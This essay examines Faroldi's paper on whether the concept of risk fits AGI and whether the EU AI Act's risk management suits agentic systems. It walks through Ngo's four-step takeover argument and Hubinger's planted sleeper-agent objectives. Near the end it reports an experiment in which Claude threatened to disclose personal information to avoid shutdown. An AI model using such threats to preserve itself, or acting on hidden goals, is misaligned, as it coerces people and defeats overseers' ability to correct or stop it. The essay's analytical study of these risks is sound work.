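# Federico Faroldi's "Risk and artificial general intelligence": does the concept of risk apply to AGI?

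## The paper, its question and its basic terms

*Risk and artificial general intelligence* is a nine-page paper by the philosopher Federico L.G. Faroldi, published in *AI & Society* in July 2024. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do the range of things a person can do. Some researchers think it could cause human extinction or something comparably bad, and they usually call it an existential risk. The European Union built its main AI law, the AI Act, around a notion of risk that comes from product safety. Faroldi asks whether the concept of risk applies to AGI.

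The paper defends the theses that current definitions of risk do not capture the existential risks people attribute to AGI, and that the risk-based rules of the AI Act do not suit systems that are truly general and act as agents. These theses concern the nature of the supposed risk and whether regulators can handle it with the tools that work for products such as toasters and lifts. People who disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is can therefore accept both.

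Faroldi is a professor at the University of Pavia in Italy and affiliate faculty at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley. Faroldi's homepage lists a doctorate in logic and philosophy and research interests in AI regulation and deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. In a profile for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, Faroldi says the aim is to define existential risk so that risk-management standards, and the laws that adopt them, can take account of it. The paper therefore does not argue against regulating AI.

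Faroldi presented the argument in a talk, *A(G)I and Risk* (2024), on 18 April 2024. He opened by asking whether the risk-based framework is adequate for AGI and answered no, mainly because AI is moving "from products to agents". *AI & Society* received the manuscript on 30 May, accepted it on 25 June and published it online on 9 July. It appeared in print in April 2025, in volume 40, issue 4. The AI Act did not yet bind anyone when Faroldi wrote the paper, because it entered into force in August 2024.

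### What counts as AGI

In the talk, Faroldi defines general AI as a highly autonomous, non-specialized system that can learn as broad a range of tasks as a human (biological differences aside) and perform them at least as well as the average human, a lower standard than expert performance. On this account, generality comes in degrees and does not depend on whether a machine really has a mind or only behaves as though it had one.

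Faroldi includes autonomy in the definition of AGI, which is contestable. In an episode of the podcast AXRP, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), the AI researcher Richard Ngo explains AGI in terms of performance, as AI that does about as well as humans on a wide range of tasks. Ngo treats the claim that such AI would be an autonomous agent as a separate one that needs its own argument. Under Faroldi's definition, little further argument is needed to show that an AGI is an agent, but Faroldi's conclusions would not automatically apply to a system with human breadth that only ever answers questions, if people could build one.

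AGI is easy to confuse with generative AI, which produces text, images or other data in response to prompts, using patterns learned from its training data. A program that paints pictures on request is generative but far from general, while a general system might do most of its work by moving a robot's arms.

The AI Act's term "general-purpose AI model" sounds closer, but its definition doesn't compare models with humans or require autonomy. A model qualifies if it displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many downstream products. GPT-4 already qualifies. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that the definition covers only models, not systems or AI in general. In the talk, Faroldi complains that the regulatory framework seems to have lost the distinction between generative and general AI.

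Superintelligence is AI that surpasses human intelligence. An AGI in Faroldi's sense could be no more intelligent than an ordinary person, so the paper's subject includes systems less capable than the ones that frighten people most.

### Agential systems

Much of the argument depends on what Faroldi calls an *agential system*. The definition in the talk has three clauses: the system may find new means to a given end; it may pursue new, unexpected intermediate goals; it may even pursue a new final goal. Faroldi doesn't join the clauses with "and" or "or", so it is unclear whether a system must satisfy all three or just one.

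A thermostat has one end, the temperature somebody set, and one means, switching the heating on or off, so it fails every clause of the definition of "agential". But it comes fairly close to satisfying a definition Faroldi quotes from Russell, in which an intelligent agent perceives its environment and acts to maximize its chance of reaching its objectives. "Agential" is therefore much narrower than "agent" in the textbook sense.

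A plain chatbot that answers a question and then stops is hard to classify. It may well solve a problem in a way that nobody had thought of, which is a new means to a given end. If meeting one clause is enough to make a system agential, then the chatbot is agential, as is any decent chess program, and the contrast between tools and agents that Faroldi cares about disappears. Faroldi does not seem to want this result, since a later policy brief, *Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation* (Faroldi 2026), counts systems that respond to a prompt and then stop as tool-like.

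A coding agent is a system that writes, tests and deploys software by itself once a user has given it a task. Asked to fix a bug, it may decide that it must first upgrade a library or read a configuration file that the user never mentioned. People use it precisely because it finds its own means and sets its own intermediate goals. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) explains that users often cannot specify every step in advance, so they state an end and some constraints and leave the system to develop the means. This unpredictability is part of what makes the product useful, and a manufacturer could not remove it the way it would remove a defect.

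It is much less clear whether a coding agent may adopt a new final goal, since its goal comes from the user. The nearest thing to evidence in the talk is 2024 work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues on "sleeper agents", language models that behave helpfully in most situations but pursue a different objective when the opportunity arises. Hubinger and colleagues planted this behaviour on purpose, and the standard safety training of the time did not remove it. Their result is therefore evidence about whether a hidden objective would survive training, but much weaker evidence about whether a system would develop one on its own.

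The definition makes most sense if new means and new intermediate goals are its core and a new final goal is an extreme case, as the word "even" suggests. On this reading, coding agents are already agential, with or without AGI. Faroldi seems to intend this, because the talk concludes that risk management looks inadequate for truly agential systems, "be they general or not".

### Existential risk and the control argument

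Faroldi adopts the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of an existential risk as one that threatens "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction is the standard example, but Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains why the definition must cover other outcomes too. Humanity might survive a nuclear war but never rebuild an advanced civilization, or a totalitarian regime might take permanent control of the world and keep most future people in misery. Either loss could be about as bad as extinction. Extinction itself counts only if it is *premature*, since humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does.

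Greaves also raises the difficulty of knowing whether an existential catastrophe has happened. If an event is an existential catastrophe only when it actually destroys a large part of the value of humanity's future, then people living just after a totalitarian takeover could not be sure that they had witnessed one, because the regime might yet fall. Greaves considers definitions based on expected value or lost potential partly to deal with such problems. This is awkward for a regulator who wants a list of possible harms, because the event at the top of the list may be one that nobody could identify with certainty even after it had occurred.

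A catastrophic risk, by contrast, is a risk of very large harm from which humanity could still recover, such as a pandemic that kills tens of millions. People use the term loosely. In the talk, Faroldi borrows a list of "catastrophic" AI risks from Dan Hendrycks and colleagues: malicious use, a race between states or companies, organizational accidents, and rogue AI, where humans lose control of their AI systems. Most of these concern what people do with AI or fail to do about it, and Faroldi places organizational accidents among the better-understood traditional risks. Rogue AI, however, would be an existential risk if the loss of control were permanent, and the shift from products to agents matters most for this danger.

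Faroldi takes an account of how that could happen from Ngo's 2020 report *AGI safety from first principles*. Faroldi calls it "the control argument", while Ngo calls it the "second species" argument, because humanity would become only the second most powerful species on Earth. The argument has four steps.

1. People will build AIs much more intelligent than humans. This is the bridge from AGI to superintelligence, and Ngo describes several ways across it: many copies of an AGI could work together, AIs could learn from one another as humans do through culture, and AIs could improve the process that trains them.
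2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals. A very capable system that answered questions and wanted nothing would stop the argument here. Ngo treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree, which depends on abilities such as planning and sensitivity to distant consequences.
3. The goals will be misaligned with human ones, meaning that they aim at outcomes people would not want and that pursuing them comes at the expense of what people do want. Faroldi mentions two ways in which this could come about by accident. Developers may reward the wrong behaviour, or they may reward the right behaviour and still get a system that has learned some other goal that happened to fit the training.
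4. The development of such AIs will lead to their gaining control of humanity's future. Ngo distinguishes a single AGI that seizes power through technological breakthroughs from a group of misaligned AGIs that gain influence until they outweigh humans and aligned AIs together. Which of these happens, if either does, depends on the speed of AI development, how transparent the systems are, how tightly people constrain their deployment, and how well humans coordinate.

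Ngo claims only that there is a "significant chance" of all this, absent a concerted effort to prevent it. Faroldi's slide omits this qualification and presents the steps as flat predictions. This is unfortunate because Faroldi's question is about the qualification. It is easy to say that there is a significant chance of losing control of the future, but much harder to say what probability and severity a regulator should record.

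The argument does not depend on the most extreme clause in the definition of an agential system. In Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, which *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) retells, a superintelligence with the goal of making paperclips kills everyone so that nobody can switch it off. Its final goal never changes, and the harm comes from its intermediate goals. Today's coding agents already choose their own intermediate goals, on a much smaller scale.

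The argument does need superintelligence, but Faroldi's theses don't all depend on it equally. Rejecting Ngo's opening step removes the main example of a risk that current definitions supposedly fail to capture. The thesis about the AI Act depends less on superintelligence, because a system doesn't have to be more intelligent than any human to have uses that a list of foreseeable uses leaves out.

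### The AI Act in outline

The EU AI Act sorts AI mostly by use. According to Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, it prohibits some uses, regulates high-risk ones tightly, attaches transparency duties to limited-risk ones and leaves minimal-risk ones largely alone. The high-risk rules depend on a system's *intended purpose*, the use for which its provider supplies it, and they require the provider to run a risk-management system. General-purpose AI models have no single purpose, so they have separate rules. Their providers must supply documentation and information. Some of these models also carry *systemic risk*, a large-scale risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The Act's preamble gives examples, reproduced in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), that range from major accidents to damage to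 democratic processes. Providers of models with systemic risk must also carry out adversarial testing, report incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The law presumes systemic risk once training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. AI agents have no category of their own. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within AI Act* states that the existing definitions are sufficient to cover them. This settles that the rules apply to agents, but it leaves open whether a provider can carry them out.

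### The work the paper draws on

The paper draws on philosophical work about existential risk and legal work about the AI Act. Besides the work of Ord and Greaves, the most relevant philosophical contribution is Kasirzadeh's distinction between two routes to catastrophe. Ord thinks of an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event, and most writing about AI has also pictured one, in which a superintelligence arrives and humanity loses. Kasirzadeh calls this the decisive hypothesis and contrasts it with an accumulative hypothesis, on which many smaller disruptions from AI weaken institutions, markets and public trust until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse.

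The danger Faroldi chose, that of the control argument, belongs mostly to the decisive picture, but some of the complaints in the talk fit the accumulative picture better. Faroldi says in the talk that most of the problems at issue probably result from combined interactions at scale over a long period, which testers would struggle to simulate before release. Kasirzadeh says that the probabilistic and statistical interpretations of existential risk deserve a detailed investigation elsewhere. Faroldi's thesis about definitions amounts to the claim that such an investigation will face difficulties.

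The legal writers mostly take the concept of risk as given and ask how to apply it well. Jonas Schuett's *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) analyses Article 9, the Act's key provision on risk management, as it stood when the law was still a proposal. Schuett wanted to help the people revising the draft and those writing the accompanying technical standards. Novelli, Casolari and colleagues are more critical in *Taking AI Risks Seriously* (2023). They object that the Act's risk tiers depend on broad fields of application, so regulators may misjudge how large a risk is, especially for general-purpose AI, whose uses are unpredictable. They propose assessing concrete scenarios, using a method adapted from climate science that breaks a risk down into its determinants.

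Faroldi shares the complaint about general-purpose AI but doubts that a finer method would help. Novelli and colleagues assume that each scenario has a risk of a definite size, which a better model would estimate more accurately. In the talk, Faroldi grants for the sake of argument that someone could establish the probability and severity of harms. He still maintains that we couldn't isolate the particular risks to estimate, because a real agent's goals and means change.

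## Can existential catastrophe be measured as a risk?

Faroldi describes the probability of existential risks from AGI as difficult to estimate and their severity as impossible to estimate, because nobody can quantify such outcomes on familiar scales. If that is right, the concept of risk doesn't apply to them, whether or not an agent is a product.

### Six definitions of risk

The talk takes five meanings of "risk" from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), an article by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. Applied to a takeover by misaligned AGI, they look like this:

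1. *An unwanted event that may or may not occur.* The takeover itself is the risk, in the way that lung cancer is a risk for smokers.
2. *The cause of such an event.* The misaligned AGI is the risk, in the way that smoking is a health risk.
3. *The probability of such an event.* Someone might say that the risk of a takeover this century is 5%.
4. *The expectation value of such an event*, which is its probability multiplied by some measure of its severity. If deaths measure severity, a 5% chance of killing 8 billion people is a risk of 400 million deaths.
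5. *The fact that someone decides under known probabilities.* Whoever built an AGI would be taking a risk in this sense only if they knew the odds of a takeover.

The first two definitions apply to existential catastrophe because they don't require numbers. The everyday sense, in which there is a risk whenever something bad might happen, applies for the same reason. Hansson notes that much of the philosophical literature uses "risk" in this informal way, but Faroldi's list leaves it out. Ord's definition of existential risk requires only this everyday sense. Some current definitions of risk therefore do capture existential risk from AGI, so Faroldi's thesis that they don't must be about the quantitative ones.

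The fifth meaning does fail for AGI, because it requires known probabilities and nobody knows the probability of a takeover. But Hansson says that, strictly speaking, the only clear cases of known probabilities are textbook ones with fair dice and coins, so almost all real decisions fall outside the definition. It therefore isn't very interesting that AGI does too.

The definition that matters for regulation is a sixth one, from ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for people who write safety standards. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. This resembles the fourth meaning, except that probability and severity need not be multiplied. The guide defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Extinction clearly qualifies, but a bloodless takeover might not, because it could leave everyone healthy and well housed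 but permanently without a say in humanity's future. That could be an existential catastrophe on Ord's definition. The guide's maintainers could close this gap by adding an item to the list of harms.

According to the guide, the probability of harm also depends on people's exposure to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and how far the harm can be avoided or limited. The control argument mostly concerns the last of these, because humans who have lost control can no longer limit the harm. That raises the probability of harm but doesn't make it undefined. Whether the third, fourth and sixth definitions apply to AGI therefore depends on whether anyone can supply the numbers they require.

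### Very unlikely events

Faroldi lists the difficulty of assigning probabilities to very unlikely events as one of the problems for the risk framework. Engineers know how often a well-tested component fails because many copies have already failed, but nobody has such a record for AGI takeovers.

But rare events aren't always hard to assess. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) cite an expert estimate of about one in a billion per year for a large asteroid impact. Astronomers can work out whether a particular asteroid will hit the Earth by using the theory of gravity and observations of the positions, speeds and masses of the bodies involved. We have no comparable theory for AGI, and this seems a bigger obstacle than rarity. It also isn't obvious that a takeover is very unlikely. Ngo speaks of a "significant chance", and someone who puts it at 10% doesn't face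 the special problems of tiny probabilities.

Those problems arise for someone who offers reassurance. Suppose a report concludes that the probability of some catastrophe is one in a billion. As Ord and colleagues point out, this is only the probability *if the report's argument is sound*. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument. The probability we want is then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

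The report gives only P(X | A). Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The second term is then one in a million, so the total is about a thousand times the reported figure. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is a reasonable guess. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of biomedical papers which estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 of them if all journals got as much scrutiny as the top ones.

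This is a good defence against false comfort. If an AI developer announced a one-in-a-billion chance of takeover, the chance of a mistake in its analysis would be far larger than that figure. But the formula is less useful for producing a probability, because the answer depends heavily on a guess about how likely catastrophe is if the argument is flawed. Raising that guess from one in a thousand to one in ten raises the answer from one in a million to one in ten thousand, and the report's own figure makes no visible difference in either case. Ord and colleagues use the Large Hadron Collider as their test case, where it is reasonable to think a catastrophe very unlikely even if the safety argument fails. With AGI, people disagree about how likely catastrophe is without a sound safety argument.

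### Events nobody has thought of

The next difficulty Faroldi raises is that nobody can establish a probability for unknown events. *Catastrophic Risk*, by the philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson, sorts catastrophic risks by how much we know about them. We have numerical probabilities for asteroid strikes. For a climate catastrophe, we arguably have only comparisons, for example that it is at least as likely as drawing the one yellow ball from an urn of ten balls. Stefánsson thinks we arguably have neither probabilities nor comparisons for extinction caused by AI. Experts will name a probability if asked, but they would readily admit that it is a guess, and Stefánsson doubts that it is prudent to base decisions on the exact figure. We know least about the catastrophes we are not even aware of.

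People have already thought of an AGI takeover, since the control argument describes it, but they may not have thought of how it would come about. Someone can still give a probability of 5% to a takeover by any route, just as a bank can expect some fraud next year without knowing what the fraudsters will try. This is enough for an overall estimate, but an engineer can't use it to work out what to fix.

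Engineers have ways of dealing with dangers they haven't foreseen. They build bridges to carry two or three times the maximum load they predict, and they replace flammable materials instead of trying to list everything that might ignite them. Hansson observes that such measures also protect against dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability. Engineers also learn from accidents, though this only works if people survive the first ones. Before car makers introduced air bags on a large scale around 1990, engineers had tested them in different crash scenarios with dummies representing a variety of bodies, including infants and pregnant women. The air bags still injured a considerable number of people, mostly slightly, and engineers greatly reduced the injuries by studying what had happened.

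A probability can be a degree of belief, which partly answers both difficulties about probability. A person can be 5% confident that a takeover will happen without a record of past takeovers, and can give a range if 5% seems too exact. Guide 51, as Faroldi quotes it, doesn't require a probability to be an observed frequency. The concept of risk therefore applies to AGI even when the estimates are poor, but poor estimates are still a serious practical problem for regulators. If one expert says 1% and another 50%, and neither can show that the other has misread the evidence, then a legal duty that depends on the number will depend on whom the regulator asked. Faroldi himself calls the difficulties about probability only "difficult", so the claim that existential risk falls outside the definition has to rest on severity.

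### Putting extinction on the same scale as other harms

Risk calculations usually include extinction by assigning it a number. Faroldi gives the example of the legal scholar Richard Posner, who assigns a real number to the disutility, or badness, of human extinction.

If extinction counts as 8 billion deaths, it is exactly as bad as 800 catastrophes that each kill 10 million people. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction is then as bad as 8,000 certain deaths, so a project that carried that chance would be worth doing if it saved 8,001 lives.

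Many people will object that the 800 catastrophes are not equivalent to extinction, because humanity could recover from each of them, especially if they were centuries apart. One could respond that the sum left out future generations. Suppose extinction also prevents ten trillion future lives, and each counts as much as a death. Extinction then equals about a million of the smaller catastrophes, and a one-in-a-million chance of it equals about 10 million certain deaths. But extinction is still equivalent to a definite amount of ordinary harm. The same is true whatever number we pick, because for any two positive real numbers, some multiple of the smaller exceeds the larger (the Archimedean property). This property is why Faroldi sees a problem in preserving a discontinuity between catastrophic and existential risk while using real numbers.

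Defining catastrophe by a utility threshold doesn't help much. Stefánsson discusses the philosopher Martin Peterson's proposal to call an outcome catastrophic if its utility is no higher than some threshold. We could set the threshold so that only existential catastrophes count as catastrophic. But an outcome exactly at the threshold would stop being a catastrophe after the slightest improvement, and someone who maximizes expected utility would ignore the threshold anyway.

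Faroldi is right that real numbers cannot represent extinction as different in kind, meaning a harm that no amount of ordinary harm could equal. But the conclusion that real numbers cannot measure extinction also requires the premise that extinction is different in kind.

### Whether extinction deserves special treatment

Under standard decision theory, one should choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Faroldi concludes from this that an aversion to catastrophic risk is never rational in itself, and quotes Stefánsson's remark that a possible catastrophe doesn't rule out an option if the catastrophe is unlikely enough. In the full sentence, Stefánsson adds that the catastrophe need not even be unlikely if the other possible outcomes are good enough.

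However, Stefánsson is describing people who maximize expected utility, and doesn't say that everyone should. Stefánsson writes that if catastrophic outcomes are discontinuous with normal ones, it might be rational to use some other method. Faroldi's "never" therefore overstates Stefánsson's view. Other methods have a drawback, though. Peterson proved that if catastrophe is defined by a utility threshold, aversion to it violates principles weaker than those of expected utility theory.

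*Continuity and catastrophic risk* uses an example to test the intuition behind special treatment. Society is in some fantastic state, and a planner can take a gamble that would make it only marginally better, by giving one person an extra minute of happy life, but that carries some chance of an existential catastrophe. Expected utility theory implies that the planner should accept if that chance is small enough, but some people would refuse at any probability above zero.

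Stefánsson discusses a similar case, in which the prize is a 0.1% increase in global GDP, and replies that we regularly accept small risks of our own death for modest gains. For instance, we cross a road to pick up a $10 bill. The comparison is imperfect because the pedestrian risks only one life. This difference is a reason to give extinction far more weight than one death, but it isn't clearly a reason to refuse the gamble at *every* probability. The planner who refuses still faces some chance of extinction, for example from asteroids, so refusing to accept any chance of extinction would rule out every option, including doing nothing.

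### Infinitely bad outcomes

Nonstandard utilities make it possible to give extinction special treatment and still calculate. They measure value with number systems that contain infinitely large or infinitely small amounts. *Evaluating the Infinite* describes one such system, the hyperreal numbers, which extend the real numbers with infinite numbers and infinitesimals. A positive infinitesimal is greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* traces nonstandard utilities to Hausner and Thrall, and names Skala, Kannai and Lehmann among those who developed them. Faroldi's talk includes a 1974 paper by Skala in its references.

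The surreal numbers, which Chen and Rubio (2020) use in *Surreal Decisions*, give Faroldi the discontinuity that real numbers cannot. They include an infinite number ω that obeys ordinary arithmetic, so half of ω is less than ω, ω + 1 is more than ω, and ω − ω is zero. Suppose each death counts as 1 and extinction as ω. Eight hundred catastrophes of 10 million deaths each come to 8 billion, and a trillion of them to 10^19, but both totals are smaller than ω. A 1% chance of extinction is still better than a 50% chance, because 0.01ω is less than 0.5ω. If extinction counted as ∞, the two chances would be equally bad, because 1% of ∞ and 50% of ∞ are both ∞.

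Such preferences can also be defended in theory. Infinite utilities conflict with continuity, one of the four axioms of standard expected utility theory. Continuity would make the planner accept a small enough chance of catastrophe. Herzberg (2011), in *Hyperreal Expected Utilities and Pascal's Wager*, proves a version of the theory for hyperreal utilities that replaces continuity with a weaker axiom, under which the acceptable chance may be infinitesimal. Lehmann, in *Nonstandard numbers for qualitative decision making*, defends such preferences with the case of a patient who will die within weeks without an operation, but whom the operation may kill at once. Lehmann sees no ground for calling it irrational outright if the patient prefers surgery at any positive chance of a long and happy life, however small.

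A drawback of this scale is that any positive real-valued probability of extinction, however small, outweighs every finite harm, because even one trillionth of ω is larger than any finite number. A government that used this scale would have to let 10 million people die if doing so lowered the probability of extinction by one in a trillion. Almost every large decision probably changes the probability of extinction by a minute amount, so ordinary deaths would matter only when two options carried exactly the same probability of extinction. Under Lehmann's rule, they would not matter even then, because the rule treats differences that are infinitesimal relative to the total as zero.

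Pascal's wager has the same structure. Pascal argued that we should live religiously because any chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. Chen and Rubio show that with several possible gods, who reward different people, the best choice depends on how probable each god is. The same is true of extinction, since a technology that might destroy humanity might also save it from an asteroid. Each option then has an infinite term, and the better option is the one with the lower probability of extinction. With nonstandard utilities, the decision therefore depends on probabilities, which Faroldi thinks are difficult to estimate, and even on differences between them that are too small for anyone to estimate.

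One way to avoid infinite expected harm is to give some risks an infinitesimal probability. If extinction has infinite harm ω and a new toaster has a 1/ω chance of causing it, the expected harm is (1/ω) × ω = 1, which is finite. Chen and Rubio argue that infinitesimal degrees of belief are coherent. But a regulator would have to decide which products get an infinitesimal probability and which get one in a trillion, and no test could distinguish the two.

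Faroldi may have a solution in mind. The slide that calls severity impossible to quantify adds "but see Faroldi and Zanetti 2024", an unpublished manuscript called *On How Much It Matters: The Mathematics of Existential Risk*. The slides don't describe its contents. The title and the reference to Skala suggest that it uses something like nonstandard utilities, but this is only a guess.

Guide 51 doesn't require severity to be a number. The UK's National Risk Register compares such different threats as pandemics and cyber attacks by placing them on a grid of likelihood and impact categories. A regulator could add a top category for existential outcomes and stipulate that no amount of lesser harm adds up to one. That would still combine probability and severity, so "impossible" overstates the difficulty. But the regulator couldn't use the grid to decide how much ordinary harm we should accept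 to make an existential catastrophe less likely. That decision requires an exchange rate between the two, and people who think extinction is different in kind deny that one exists.

### Risk modelling for advanced AI

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, apply the Guide 51 definition to advanced AI and argue that established methods can make this practical. For them, a risk model combines a scenario, which lays out the causal steps from a hazard to a harm, with estimates of the likelihood and severity of the events in that scenario. Where data are lacking, the estimates can come from structured questioning of experts, and modellers should revise them as tests and incidents supply new evidence. Touzet and colleagues criticize AI developers for mostly measuring what their models can do, which is only an input to a risk estimate.

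The control argument can serve as a scenario of this kind, with invented numbers. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people build superintelligent AIs. If they do, there is a 50% chance that the AIs are autonomous agents with large-scale goals. If they are, there is a 30% chance that those goals are misaligned, and if so, a 20% chance that the AIs gain control. Multiplying these gives 2.4%. Doubling the last two figures gives 9.6%, while halving them gives 0.6%, so fairly modest disagreements about two steps change the answer by a factor of sixteen. The estimate is very imprecise but still usable, because people can see where they disagree and look for evidence about, say, how often training produces misaligned goals. Each figure has to assume that the earlier steps have happened, and published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to neglect such dependencies, according to Touzet and colleagues.

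Such a model still covers only the scenarios that somebody has written down, and it doesn't resolve the question of severity. Touzet and colleagues compared five fields, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that each combines probability estimates with deterministic guarantees against events it regards as unacceptable. They want the same for AI, but they acknowledge that developers cannot give strong guarantees for current models, whose inner workings come from an opaque training process rather than a design specified by hand. They call for research into AI systems whose safety people can verify. They thereby concede a good part of Faroldi's case, since their position means that estimating probability and severity is not enough for the worst outcomes. But they would add guarantees to risk management, whereas Faroldi wants to move away from traditional notions of risk.

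## Why the EU AI Act's idea of risk does not fit general agents

Even with a good way to measure existential risk, a company that wanted to sell an AGI in the EU as a high-risk system would still have to run the risk-management system that Article 9 of the AI Act requires. In the talk, Faroldi goes through the duties in that article and concludes that only one of them can be met for an AGI.

The duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them that summer. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, give the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

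### The duties in Article 9

Article 9 covers risks that arise when people use a system for its intended purpose or misuse it in reasonably foreseeable ways. The provider has to do the following:

1. *Identify the known and foreseeable risks.* Faroldi calls this impossible, because we don't know exactly what AGI will look like or be able to do, and so we have no information to work from.
2. *Estimate them.* Here Faroldi's reason is the difficulty of measuring existential risk.
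3. *Evaluate them*, which means deciding whether they are acceptable. Faroldi thinks this is possible, because existential risks should never be acceptable.
4. *Eliminate or reduce them through design, as far as possible.* This seems to require an aligned AGI. Faroldi says that no theory guarantees alignment even for narrow AI, and that misalignment turns up across machine-learning techniques.
5. *Mitigate and control whatever remains.* Faroldi thinks this is hardly possible, because a misaligned AGI may take control.
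6. *Inform and train users.* A provider can't warn users about the dangers of a truly autonomous system if it can't anticipate how the system will cause them.
7. *Test the system.* Faroldi says testing is out of the question, because nobody can deploy an AGI before safely eliminating these risks.

Calling identification "impossible" is too strong, because the control argument already identifies a risk. A provider could write down today that its system might take control of humanity's future. The provider couldn't list every risk, but Article 9 covers only known and foreseeable ones. Faroldi also imagines someone analysing AGI in general, whereas a real provider could study its particular system.

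Faroldi's argument about mitigation relies on the assumption that an AGI can defeat its controls. But his definition of AGI requires only average human ability, and we have long experience of controlling people of average ability against their will. An AGI that could copy itself would be harder to control, but this ability is a further assumption. His argument about testing works only if testing requires deployment, and developers routinely test systems before releasing them.

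The step that Faroldi thinks possible causes the most trouble for the argument. Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be acceptable. If existential risks are never acceptable and the provider can't eliminate them, the provider may not sell the system. On this reading, the AGI has failed a sound test, just as a toaster would if nobody could stop it from catching fire. To show that risk management is the wrong tool, Faroldi needs to argue that the duties make no sense for an agent, which is a stronger claim than that no AGI could meet them.

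### Purposes and goals

The talk does contain such an argument. Its steps are roughly these:

1. Product risk is relative to an intended purpose. The provider decides what the product is for, works out how people will use and misuse it, and looks for harms within those limits.
2. A general agent has no specific intended purpose, and may set some of its purposes itself.
3. Without those limits, nobody can separate one particular risk from the rest. Faroldi thinks this holds even if we know how probable and severe the harms are and have an acceptable way to combine the two, because a real agent keeps adjusting its goals and means to its environment.
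4. The only precautions left are therefore ones that don't depend on particular risks. Faroldi has in mind maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, whatever the probabilities.

In the 2026 policy brief, Faroldi contrasts a coffee machine with a coding agent. People can misuse a coffee machine in a small number of ways, such as running it without water or touching the hot plate, and an engineer can address each one with a cut-off switch or a warning label. A coding agent can chain its actions in sequences that no developer anticipated, so its possible behaviours approach "whatever is computable". Even an agent that chooses among only ten actions at each of twenty steps has 10^20 possible sequences, too many for anyone to check. A coding agent can also change the probability of harm while it runs, for instance by sending an email or modifying a file.

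The number of sequences matters less than it seems to. A driver can make many different steering movements, but insurers can estimate the risk of driving because they count accidents rather than movements. A provider could likewise estimate how often an agent deletes a customer's database, however it does so. Faroldi could reply that insurers have records of millions of fairly similar drivers, whereas an agent may discover a kind of harm that nobody has listed. That difference is real, but it is a lack of evidence about probabilities, and the argument was supposed to work even if we knew them.

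The claim that an agent may set its own purposes is also ambiguous. In the Act, the intended purpose is the provider's, so an agent that adopts a new goal doesn't lose its intended purpose. A farmer still keeps a sheepdog for herding sheep, even though the dog has goals of its own. The argument therefore contains two objections, one about generality and one about agency.

The complaint about generality is that a general agent's purpose is too broad to guide a risk assessment. A provider could declare that its agent is for "helping users", but an assessor could not tell from this which risks to look for. Any purpose narrow enough to be useful would misdescribe a system that people value because it does whatever they need.

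The complaint about agency is that even a precise purpose can be a poor guide to what a system will do. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude had to stock items that employees would want, set prices and make a profit. It repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost, and once offered to deliver products in person. In another experiment, Anthropic put Claude in a simulated company with a broad goal, such as promoting US industrial competitiveness. Claude learned from internal emails that managers planned to shut it down, and threatened to disclose personal information unless they cancelled the plan. Its assigned goal had not changed, but no reasonable user would have intended it to make such a threat. Both cases support Faroldi's argument without relying on claims about AGI.

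However, a provider can isolate some risks without predicting what an agent will do. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that summarizes a user's emails. The agent may still delete emails after being told not to. But if the software connecting it to the inbox offers no way to delete or send messages, it can't do either through that connection, whatever its goals. Similarly, an agent that runs a vending machine can't lose more than the money and stock it controls.

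The claim that nobody can isolate particular risks is false for agents with narrow access. It becomes more plausible as access widens, and an agent that does whatever the user needs will need wide access. Nannini and colleagues cite a survey of attacks on agents, which found that current defences don't stop agents from doing harm with permissions they legitimately hold. The difficulty of isolating risks therefore grows with an agent's access, whereas Faroldi says the nature of real agents "seems to conceptually preclude" isolating them.

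### Systems without a specific purpose

The Act does have ways of dealing with systems that lack a specific purpose. Gardhouse and colleagues report that under draft guidelines from May 2026, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider explicitly limits its purpose and excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant materials, including instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer isn't enough if those materials indicate that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. As a result, according to Nannini and colleagues, companies that build general-purpose agent platforms can either restrict what customers do with the platform or design it for the strictest rules that any foreseeable use would trigger.

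This determines which rules apply, but it doesn't help with Faroldi's problem. A provider whose general agent counts as high-risk must carry out the Article 9 analysis, and the agent's purpose is still too broad to guide that analysis.

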